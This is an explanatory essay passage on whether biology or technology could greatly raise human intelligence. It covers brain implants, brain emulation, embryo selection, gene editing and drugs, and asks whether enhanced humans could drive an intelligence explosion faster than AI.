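These trials recruited people who had lost speech or movement through illness or injury, and measured how well the device restored it, not whether anyone reasoned better. The nearest thing to cognitive enhancement is a 2018 experiment by researchers at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California, who used electrodes already in the brains of epilepsy patients. They recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the brain with versions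 of those patterns. The patients' scores on tests of memory for pictures rose by about 35%. Many people with epilepsy have poor memories to begin with, so it's unclear whether a healthy person would gain anything. Even if they did, remembering pictures better is far from being better at research.

Companies nevertheless have larger ambitions. Musk has presented Neuralink's implant as a way for people to achieve symbiosis with AI. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it wanted to join biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of inserting electrodes into the brain. If that worked, healthy people might be much more willing to use a brain-computer interface, but the announcement described a research programme, not a device that had made anyone more intelligent.

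### Running a brain as software

Whole brain emulation would remove the problem of connecting a brain to a computer by moving the mind onto the computer. Whether or not we class the result as AI, the process has three steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. With present methods this works only on dead tissue.
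2. **Model.** Software traces each neuron and its connections through the images. Researchers then have to work out how strongly each connection acts, how it changes with experience and how each type of cell behaves.
3. **Run.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons together, with some simulated body or other source of input and output.

Scanning has progressed the most. In 1986, biologists published an almost complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024, an international team led from Princeton University published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

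In mammals, researchers have concentrated on mapping small pieces of brain. In 2025 a consortium described a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The consortium had recorded the activity of many of the neurons while the mouse was alive. A team from Harvard and Google had mapped a similar volume of human brain the year before, producing 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of images. A whole human brain is more than a million times as large, so imaging it at the same resolution would produce well over a billion terabytes.

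The worm shows why modelling may be the hardest step. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for about forty years but still can't use it to predict the animal's behaviour reliably. In 2023 another Princeton group stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and measured how the others responded. The responses differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect distant cells they aren't directly connected to. An emulation built from the diagram alone would leave these signals out.

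An incomplete model can still be useful. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues built a computer model of the fly's brain from its wiring and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But the model gave every neuron the same basic properties and could not learn, so it reproduced a few reflexes rather than the full behavior of an individual fly.

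The largest simulations are even less faithful. In 2025 a team that included the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The researchers arranged the connections according to statistics about mouse brains in general, so the simulation had none of the memories or habits of an individual mouse, which an emulation would have to preserve.

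## Can biology make humans much more intelligent?

Some people already reason far better than most, whereas nobody has yet seen a brain reason better because it has a computer attached. Biologists can compare those people's DNA with everyone else's and try to produce more brains like theirs, without first working out why they reason so well. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), a former AI-safety researcher who now promotes work on reproductive genetics, calls this copying nature's work. The methods are choosing among embryos, editing embryos' DNA and editing the brain cells of adults.

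### How genes affect IQ

Test makers scale IQ to an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of 15 points. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and perhaps more among adults. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics, which tests embryos, shortened this on New York subway posters to "IQ is 50% genetic". The figure means that the variance would fall by about half if everyone grew up in the same environment, not that half of any one person's intelligence comes from genes.

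No single gene accounts for much of the variation in intelligence. Thousands of variants, which are places in the DNA where people commonly differ, each have a very small effect. Suppose there are 10,000 variants, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each variant, one from each parent, so the average person has 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation is about 71 copies, the same as for the number of heads in 20,000 coin tosses. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, 71 more favourable copies would raise IQ by 10.6 points, or 0.15 points per copy.

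Finding an effect of 0.15 points takes data on hundreds of thousands of people. Geneticists estimate the effect of each variant, then add up the effects of the variants a person carries to get that person's polygenic score. Scores based on the largest published studies of intelligence, from 2018, explained between 4% and 5% of the variance among people outside those studies.

A genetic score partly reflects a person's surroundings rather than their own brain. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that genetically similar people tend to live in similar places and circumstances. Parents also provide the home their children grow up in. If parents with a certain variant read to their children more, the parents' variant will predict good test results even in children who did not inherit it.

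Siblings provide a fairer test because they share their parents and usually their home, and chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene each child gets. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* describes such a study, using data on twins from ages seven to 26. For some traits, the scores predict much less among siblings than among unrelated people. Emily Merchant, a critic of embryo screening quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour.

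Intelligence scores seem to hold up better. The scientists behind one commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found that its effect was only 12% smaller than among unrelated people. But they keep the way it is calculated secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it to check its accuracy. The score also works less well for people who aren't of European descent. Its effect among African American children was about two-thirds as large as among people of European descent.

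The most recent figures come from Nucleus, which released a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Its intelligence score explains about 19% of the variance in ability among siblings, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The height score explains 43% of the variance in height among siblings, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

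The 19% is adjusted for the unreliability of the test. The Biobank's reasoning test has thirteen questions and takes a few minutes, so a person who takes it twice often gets different results. A genetic score may therefore predict the underlying ability better than it predicts the test result. The correction is standard and reasonable, but it makes a big difference. In the other commercial team's data, it raises the figure for siblings from about 13% to 21%.

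### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a clinic can test a few cells from each before the parents decide which one to use. Here is how much IQ they could gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score, if the score explained 10% of the variance:

1. The standard deviation of the score in the whole population, measured in IQ points, would be 15 × √0.10, or 4.7.
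2. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. On average they have half as much genetic variance, so their standard deviation is 4.7 ÷ √2, or 3.4 points.
3. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
4. The expected gain is 3.4 × 1.54, or about 5 points.

The gain is relative to picking one of the same embryos at random. This table repeats the calculation for other scores and other numbers of embryos:

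| Variance explained | Spread among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about the level of the 2018 scores) | 2.4 points | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% (roughly all common variants) | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% (all genetic effects) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Freedom Bunker reports that a 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain from selecting the best of five embryos at about 2.5 IQ points, and the best of ten at about 3. The gain from selection has therefore roughly doubled in seven years. A genetic score that captured every common variant perfectly would add only about two points to the present gain from ten embryos, so the gain cannot keep doubling. Using more embryos wouldn't help much, since the best of a thousand is only about twice as far above average as the best of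 ten.

Nucleus advertises a 14-point difference in IQ, which is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among ten embryos. According to the company's own technical paper, choosing the best embryo instead of an average one yields half that difference. The average is the better comparison, because parents who don't test their embryos have no way to pick out the worst one.

Most couples would gain less than the table suggests. Many transfers fail to produce a baby, and the parents then have to use their second choice. For a couple with five embryos and an even chance of success with each transfer, the expected gain from Nucleus's score would drop from 5.4 points to about 3. Some couples also have very few embryos. Spencer Moore, a geneticist at the embryo-testing company Herasight, and his wife had only two viable ones, according to Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*.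 They were trying to reduce the risk of autism, but choosing by IQ with a score like Nucleus's would have given them an expected gain of 2.6 points.

Parents could also easily choose the wrong embryo. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as studies usually find, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to be the more intelligent one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice were random. ESHRE, the European society for fertility specialists, similarly said that polygenic disease scores can identify groups at risk but are "highly unreliable" for individuals.

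A small rise in average IQ matters more at the top of the range. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, but among children whose average was seven points higher, it would be about one in 180. Live Science quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the testing company Genomic Prediction, as saying that people would be interested in a test that made a child three times as likely to get into MIT. A threefold increase would be plausible if admission depended only on IQ, but it does not.

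### Repeated selection in the laboratory

In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the best-known estimates of what embryo selection might achieve. They assumed that geneticists would eventually know all the genetic effects, as in the last row of the table. One round of choosing the best of ten embryos would then add 11.5 IQ points.

They also considered selecting several times before anyone is born. Biologists would turn stem cells from the highest-scoring embryo into eggs and sperm, use these to make a new batch of embryos with a higher average score, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds would add less than 65 points and ten rounds less than 130.

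At Nucleus's accuracy, ten rounds of selection would add at most 71 points, and probably much less. Each round uses up some of the variation that selection depends on. The score also gets less accurate, because it relies partly on variants that have no effect themselves but sit near ones that do. Every new generation of eggs and sperm reshuffles the DNA and separates some of these pairs.

Repeated selection won't be possible until biologists can make human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. They have bred healthy mice from eggs made this way, but nobody has done it with humans. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes the best-known attempt, by the start-up Conception, which wants to turn blood cells into eggs and has funding from Sam Altman. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and fertilized them. About 9% developed into early embryos, all with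 the wrong chromosomes.

Benson-Tilsen favours a version that skips the embryos. Laboratories would make stem cells go through the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm, select the best results, and repeat. He thinks the technique, if developed, could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. He estimates the benefit from a published score that explains more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so each standard deviation of the score is worth at least a third of a standard deviation of IQ. Ten would be worth at least 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points.

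The overview opens with a table comparing the methods, with repeated warnings that its numbers are made up. The 50-point gain, by contrast, was calculated, but it rests on two assumptions. The first is how much of the variance comes from the child's own genes. If it were only 5%, the gain would be 34 points. The second, more important assumption is that effects keep adding up in the same way far beyond the scores of anyone who has ever lived.

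### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose from the variants the parents have, whereas editing could add favourable ones that neither parent carries, though it would take many edits. In the simplified model with 10,000 equal variants, changing 100 copies would add 15 points. Real variants differ in size, so an editor could start with those that have the largest effects. But geneticists often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect. That hardly matters in selection, because neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, but an editor would often change the wrong one. If only one edit in five hit the right variant, it would take 500 edits to add 15 points.

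Each edit also risks damaging the DNA. If 99% of edits went perfectly, a set of 100 edits would all go perfectly in 37% of embryos. With 1,000 edits, that would fall to about one embryo in 23,000.

The usual CRISPR method, which cuts both strands of the DNA, can cause the loss of large pieces of a chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes one letter of the DNA without cutting both strands. A team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University tried it on fertilized eggs and two-cell embryos that couples had donated. Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* reports that base editing avoided the usual damage to chromosomes.

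The team edited two genes, one that affects cholesterol and one involved in making haemoglobin before birth. In some experiments it changed both in the same embryo, which is still far short of 100 edits. Fanpage.it's *Prima modifica genetica di precisione di due geni in embrioni umani* adds that some embryos had small insertions or deletions, and that the number of changes in the wrong place depended on the molecule that guided the editor to its target. Embryos that received the editor as a protein developed normally for the first few days, but those that received it as RNA stopped developing. The researchers said the method was still far from clinical use.

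To deal with editing errors, Benson-Tilsen proposes editing stem cells instead of embryos. A laboratory could edit a dish of cells, read their DNA and keep only the ones without mistakes. The difficulty is turning an edited cell into a baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell from a dish doesn't have the right ones. He considers this the main bottleneck and an unsolved problem. Even if someone solved it, the babies would need to grow up before they could do research.

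### Editing adults

Editing adults' brains would avoid the wait, and adults can consent to the risk. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a base editor made specially for him, which corrected a harmful mutation in his liver. The liver is a convenient target because it readily takes up the tiny fat particles that carried the editor. A treatment for intelligence would have to get through the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, then make hundreds of different changes in many of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

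Much of the benefit might also come too late. Many of the variants associated with intelligence lie near genes that are active while the brain is growing, so editing them in a forty-year-old might do little. Other variants affect how neurons signal to one another and might still make a difference. Nobody knows what share of the variants belongs to each group. Suppose a set of edits would add 40 IQ points at conception. If half of the variants still mattered in adulthood, half of the neurons received the editor and half of the edits worked, an adult would gain about 5 points.

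Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. He doesn't show how he arrived at it, so it is best read as a guess. He also mentions two alternatives that sound even more speculative. Doctors might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, though this would add only about 0.1% to its neuron count. Or researchers might find signalling molecules that restore a childlike ability to learn, but he says he hasn't looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense.

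### Drugs and stimulation

Existing drugs do little to improve healthy people's mental performance. In 2020 a team led by the psychologist Carl Roberts combined the results of many trials and found that modafinil, a treatment for sleepiness, improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Amphetamine did not reliably help. On the IQ scale, these gains would be about two and three points, and they would last only until the drug wore off.

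Even those points may not make anyone better at hard problems. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman, Peter Bossaerts and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the same three drugs before asking them to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked harder and longer but chose less well. Those who did best on a placebo tended to get worse on the drugs.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp has a similarly mixed record. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed experiments that gave healthy adults a single session of weak direct current and found no reliable effect on thinking. In a later trial of 150 people aged 65 to 88, four daily sessions improved memory for lists of words for at least a month. But it's easier to restore an ability that has declined with age than to raise one above its normal level.

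Benson-Tilsen thinks stimulation can at best remove obstacles to thinking without raising the limit on what a person can understand. He dismisses "smart" drugs as "weaksauce". His objection fits the trials so far, although nobody has tested thousands of possible drugs for their effect on healthy people's intelligence.

### What companies sell and regulators allow

By late 2026, companies in the United States were selling embryo selection for intelligence. Live Science names four companies that rank embryos by polygenic scores (Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus), though not all of them predict IQ. Nucleus also tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Herasight claimed at its 2025 launch that using its predictor would add six to nine IQ points, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based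 Embryo Selection* recounts, and accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions.

Polygenic embryo screening costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, according to WYSU (2026), while City News Service gives a range of $50,000 to $200,000 for a full cycle. In 2025, probably only hundreds of children worldwide had been chosen this way, and the oldest were about five. None is yet old enough for an IQ test to show whether the predictions of their adult IQ were right.

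The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening for disease was unproven and that doctors should use it only in supervised research. Its statement, ASRM (2025), is professional guidance without legal force. The society considers choosing embryos for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the embryo screening company Nucleus Genomics change its claims about disease, height, eye colour and IQ. The watchdog objected that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo in a group would have the highest IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) says the company would appeal. A week later Nucleus launched its new models.

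Other countries are stricter about testing. British clinics can test embryos only for conditions that the regulator has approved, and intelligence is not one of them.

Almost no country allows the birth of gene-edited children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them. In the United States, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of such pregnancies since the end of 2015. In May 2025 several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

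Investors have nevertheless started to fund the research. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million from Altman and others to study embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics, another American start-up, has similar plans. Both say they want to prevent disease, not raise intelligence, but a safe way to make many edits would work for either purpose.

### Going beyond the human range

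A score's accuracy among existing people doesn't show what would happen to somebody whose score was far higher than anyone's. In the simplified model, a person with all 20,000 favourable copies would have 10,000 more than average, which at 0.15 points each would add 1,500 IQ points. Nobody believes that an IQ of 1,600 means anything, so the model must break down somewhere, but we can't learn from the model where that happens. Among eight billion people, the highest score is probably a little over six standard deviations above average, and Benson-Tilsen wants to reach ten.

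Animal and plant breeding gives some reason for optimism, because it shows that traits that depend on many genes can be pushed well past their natural range. A maize experiment that began at the University of Illinois in 1896 has raised the oil content of the kernels from about 5% to over 20%, far above anything in the original plants. Modern chickens weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as a 1957 breed raised on the same feed.

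The chickens also illustrate the main worry, because fast growth has given them leg and heart problems. Progress Educational Trust's *Why using polygenic risk scores to select embryos is bad science* warns that genetic variants that look undesirable in an adult might have important functions in an embryo.

Benson-Tilsen discusses a more general form of this objection, called Algernon's law after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, whose enhanced intelligence doesn't last. If a simple change to the brain would make people more intelligent without any drawback, evolution ought to have made it already. He offers several replies:

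- Breeders and geneticists can select much more strongly than nature does, and so remove mildly harmful mutations that evolution has not had time to eliminate.
- Some old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that needs more energy is a serious problem in a famine, but not for someone with a full refrigerator.
- People may want things that evolution doesn't favour. A change that made someone more intelligent but slightly less fertile would tend to die out, though many people would accept it.

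The data on small differences are reassuring. In the study behind the secret commercial score, American children with higher scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and no more symptoms of autism. But comparing ordinary children can't show what an extreme score would do. Benson-Tilsen accepts that changing how humans come into being carries many risks, and for that reason wouldn't go beyond seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. That would be an IQ of 205, a gain of 105 points, and his own calculation for a single method gives less than half that gain.

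### IQ and research ability

Selecting for IQ is useful to the amplification route only if IQ makes people better at research, and there is good evidence that it does. In a long-running American study of gifted children, even among those who scored in the top 1% on tests at about thirteen, the highest scorers went on to earn more doctorates and patents and publish more scientific papers than the lowest.

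But IQ is not the same as research ability. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman tested Californian schoolchildren to find about 1,500 of exceptional intelligence. Two boys who scored too low to be included, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won Nobel prizes in physics, and none of the children he chose did. Nobel prizes are so rare that this is only weak evidence against IQ tests in general, and a child can have a bad day. Still, a test that excluded both of them would be a poor guide for choosing future physicists.

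Benson-Tilsen agrees that IQ is a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, but thinks it is good enough. He wants people to have more creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement as well as cleverness. Geneticists cannot make a genetic score for taste because they have no test for it that they could give to half a million people in a few minutes. Anyone who selected embryos today would be choosing children who might do better on thirteen quick questions, and hoping that the other qualities would improve too.

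## Could smarter humans set off an explosion of their own?

If embryo selection produced a generation of brilliant scientists, an intelligence explosion would still require them to make the next generation even more intelligent, and that generation to do the same. Good's argument suggests that they could, as long as each generation found a better method than the one used to produce it.

Yudkowsky thought people with brain–computer interfaces would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. Vinge expected smarter minds to create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and he did not limit this to machines.

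### What the loop needs

Smarter humans could set off an intelligence explosion only if each generation of minds produced a smarter one, the gains spread, and each generation took little time to produce the next.

To set off an intelligence explosion, enhancement would have to make people more capable than the best existing researchers. Writing for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, the philosopher John Danaher observed that Good's argument gives machines a decisive advantage over humans in every ability needed to design intelligent machines. If human ability were enough, humans would already have set off an explosion. Likewise, a treatment that turned an average person into a skilled geneticist would greatly benefit that person but would not be enough to start an explosion, because the world already has skilled geneticists.

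A few extraordinary people might not be enough either. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so if a thousand of them became twice as productive, total research would rise by only about 0.01 per cent. They would matter much more if they all worked on raising intelligence, because they would increase the output of a field of two thousand specialists that included them by half.

An AI company can copy its best model as often as its chips allow, but every enhanced person needs a separate operation, treatment or pregnancy. However, parents pass many genetic changes on to their children, whereas each generation would need new implants.

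One contributor to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of replies, expected technologies like gene therapy to spread quickly. New technologies usually start with a few rich enthusiasts and then reach most people along an S-shaped curve. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 owning one was no longer a sign of status. The contributor thought it highly unlikely that gene therapy would take more than a human generation to spread. If so, the wait for children to grow up is a bigger obstacle to the genetic version of the loop than the spread of the treatment.

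### How long does each round take?

It takes about twenty-five years to raise a child and train her as a researcher. Suppose, generously, that each generation of researchers is twice as productive as the one before. Output then grows by about 2.8% a year. If the same doubling took six months, output would grow fourfold every year. The table gives growth rates for some illustrative cycle times, assuming that every round succeeds and doubles research output:

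| Cycle time | What might take that long | Growth per year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | Raising and training a child | 2.8% | 250 years |
| 10 years | Developing a treatment for adults | 7.2% | 100 years |
| 2 years | Designing a new implant | 41% | 20 years |
| 6 months | Improving an AI or an emulated brain | 300% | 5 years |

Human research effort already grows by a few per cent a year, so another 2.8% would help but would hardly be explosive. The real figure might well be lower. If the enhanced scientists needed ten years to discover the next improvement, each round would take thirty-five years and the added growth would fall to 2%. If they started research at eighteen and found the next improvement at once, it would rise to 3.9%.

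Growth can run away only if the rounds get shorter, as the doublings of AI research do when the returns to research are high enough. If every round takes twenty-five years, four rounds take a century, even if each brings a larger gain than the last. Suppose the first enhanced generation doubled research output, the next multiplied it by four, and the two after that by eight and sixteen. After a century, output would be 1,024 times as high, an average growth rate of about 7% a year. That would transform the world, and growth would be speeding up, but people would have decades to adjust to each round.

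Repeated selection in the laboratory doesn't avoid the problem. It might fit ten genetic generations into a few months, but cells in a dish do no research, so all ten would count as one round of the loop, with a larger gain.

The first nuclear reactor shows how much the cycle time matters. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Most came out immediately, but about 0.6% emerged later, as the products of the reaction broke down, and the reaction could not grow without these delayed neutrons. It therefore doubled in intensity only every two minutes, and the team shut it down safely after twenty-eight minutes. If all the neutrons had come out immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence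 grows the way a chain reaction does, but knowing that each generation of people produces a slightly smarter one would not be enough to tell us whether to expect an explosion or a slow climb.

Yudkowsky had already applied this thought to human enhancement in 1998, on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Another member, Hal Finney, had pointed out that the singularity in one of Vinge's novels seems to come from technology that joins human minds together, without advanced AI. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) agreed that most of Vinge's early stories were about amplification, but called it a "Slow Horizon" with a relatively long takeoff, because technology has to improve the mind and then the mind has to improve the technology, whereas an AI can improve itself in a single step. He added that the methods take years to prepare and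 must begin in infancy to be truly effective. He had already considered the idea, having written guides to enhancing intelligence by brain surgery. He gave no figures, but the twenty-five-year cycle supports his view that the takeoff would be slow.

### Could the rounds be shorter?

Treating adults would remove the wait for children to grow up. New medicines usually take about ten years to get from the laboratory to approval, though scientists who tried a treatment on themselves could start using it sooner. Doctors prepared a gene-editing treatment for KJ Muldoon, a gravely ill baby, in about six months. But it made one change in his liver, and regulators would be unlikely to allow the same speed for healthy adults seeking higher intelligence. Later rounds of enhancement would also be harder, because once doctors had made the edits that still help an adult brain, the enhanced patients would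 have to discover different ones.

Implants could improve faster, because their makers can update the software without surgery. In 2024 some of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's implant pulled out of his brain, and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink restored it by changing the software. If an implant ever improved people's reasoning, the company might release better software every few months. But the brain would stay as it was while the computer improved, so after enough updates the computer would do most of the thinking.

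Emulated brains would have the shortest cycle of improvement, because their operators could change one, test it and copy the result within days. Copying alone might speed up the economy, even without any gain in intelligence. In 1998, as Yudkowsky recounts, the economist Robin Hanson modelled a world in which computers could do skilled work by running emulations. He concluded that the economy would double in a matter of months, though nobody in the model was smarter than an existing human. But emulations can be changed and copied so quickly because they are software, which also makes them closer to AI than to biology.

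Embryo selection, the method with the best evidence behind it, therefore has the longest cycle. The cycle gets shorter as computers do more of the thinking.

### Why haven't clever people made themselves cleverer?

In a 2013 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that we should look at clever people before imagining superintelligent ones. Adults with high IQs typically don't get smarter as they age. Even those who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to, and Caplan asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" A contributor to the 1998 collection had made a similar point about AI. Cognitive scientists had not used their own human-level intelligence to reach a higher level, so a machine of human ability might not manage it either.

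Some of Caplan's readers replied that people do make themselves more intelligent, by learning how to study and by using pencils, computers and organizations. Others replied that people can't, because they have no good way to change how their brains work, whereas an AI could rewrite its own code. The second reply seems better. Learning to study may help a student a great deal, but it does not let her learn ever faster without limit. Caplan's observation shows only that intelligent people can't make themselves more intelligent without a method, just as the cleverest physicians of 1850 couldn't cure pneumonia without a treatment that worked.

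Still, his objection weakens the case for the amplification route more than the case for the AI route. Scientists have studied human intelligence for over a century and have had strong reasons to try to increase it, yet the best drug they have found raises healthy people's scores by about three points for a few hours. One reader pointed out that intelligent parents do protect their children from lead and iodine deficiency. The gains are real, but they come from preventing a loss, and each can be made only once.

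Caplan also argued that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off, so the gains should get smaller. As a reader objected, that doesn't tell us where the gains will stop. Nobody alive has all the genetic variants that raise intelligence, so even a process that levels off might reach intelligence far above today's range.

### Do the easy gains run out?

Hanson's objection is about the size of the gains. In his reply to Vinge in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he described an engineer whose job is to make herself 1% smarter. If every 1% is equally hard, she finishes each step a little sooner than the last, and her intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. For example, with an invented figure of one year for the first step, infinitely many steps fit into 101 years. But if each step is 2% harder than the one before, the work gets harder faster than she gets smarter, and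 the hundredth step takes about 2.7 years.

Hanson thought the second case more realistic, because people make the easiest improvements first. His examples were:

- **Schooling.** Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further years eventually falls.
- **Factory work.** Workers get faster with practice, but the improvement slows down over time.
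- **IQ scores.** Average scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The rise was steady and did not speed up.
- **Chip design.** Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, but this did not accelerate Moore's law, because their design problems got harder too.

The rise in IQ scores is the most relevant example, since a whole population became better at tests of reasoning without setting off an intelligence explosion. But the rise probably owed a lot to schooling and nutrition, and few of the people with higher scores were trying to raise anyone's intelligence. In the other examples, too, people learned more or used better tools while their brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky argues more generally that humans invented farming, science and computers but were never able to use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve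 the brain's basic workings, so the past doesn't show what would happen if they could.

He also offers some evidence that better brains do not get drastically harder to make. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and the evidence concerns natural selection, not laboratory work. We already know that Hanson is right about embryo selection, because choosing from ever more embryos soon adds little. Enhanced scientists would have to find another method.

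Douglas Engelbart's work is the nearest thing to a real attempt at a human self-improvement loop. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), which collects a debate from 2008, Hanson imagines a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He notes that Engelbart had a similar plan in 1962, though without the aim of taking over industries. Engelbart's team built tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. As far as Hanson could see, its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools.

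Hanson argues that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users, and not just a few brilliant ideas. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly describes intelligence as a collection of many fairly specific tools. If he is right, a dozen enhanced neuroscientists could not stay far ahead of everyone else for long, and would depend on a whole society to supply the details.

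Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, meaning that the results took too long to feed back into the team's own abilities. Slow feedback is probably part of the explanation, but a word processor can help its own programmers within weeks. The gain was also too small. Better editing and file sharing save a researcher time but don't help her see why an experiment failed. Engelbart could improve his tools quickly but not the minds that used them. Embryo selection could improve minds, but only slowly.

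### Is a brain easy to improve?

Yudkowsky himself doubts amplification because the brain did not evolve to be modified. A programmer can change a line of code, run the program again, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Brains are harder to change because neurons do many jobs at once, nobody has a full description of how they work together, and a surgeon can't restore a patient's brain to its earlier state.

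Vinge took the opposite view, because amplification starts with a mind that already works. The two claims are less opposed than they seem because they concern different steps. Vinge's argument is about the first, since selecting for particular variants could produce a more intelligent person without anyone understanding how the embryo builds the brain. Yudkowsky's argument applies to every later step, when the enhanced scientists want to go back and change something. Similarly, farmers improved cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, but they had to wait for every calf to grow up.

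Because a living brain is hard to modify, the long cycle is still a problem. A brain is easiest to change before it has grown, but the change then takes about 25 years to yield results.

### Enhanced people might build AI first

Enhanced researchers could work on AI instead of brains, and they would see results much sooner. A researcher who designed a better embryo at forty would be sixty-five by the time it had become a working scientist, but she could test an improved AI within months and then run a thousand copies of it.

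Suppose, using made-up numbers, that ordinary researchers would need forty more years to build an AI that can take over AI research. Enhanced children are born today, start work in twenty-five years, and double the pace. The remaining fifteen years of work then take seven and a half, and the AI arrives after about thirty-two years. The next enhanced generation, with improvements designed by the first, could not start work until year fifty, so amplification would complete only one cycle before AI took over the research. The second generation could help build the AI only if the project needed more than seventy-five years of work at the ordinary pace.

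The doubling may be an overestimate, because AI research depends on experiments, and a brilliant researcher waits as long for chips as anyone else. But AI progress would have to be very slow to take longer than a twenty-five-year cycle.

Yudkowsky expected something like this in 1998. In his contribution to *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he wrote that the slow period of human enhancement can last a generation, after which the first enhanced people usually need less than a year to write an AI that improves itself. He presented this as a fact about intelligent species throughout the cosmos but gave no evidence for either length of time. On the mailing list, he allowed that a few "Specialists", people with altered brains, might write the last lines of the code, but he did not think humans would become the superintelligence.

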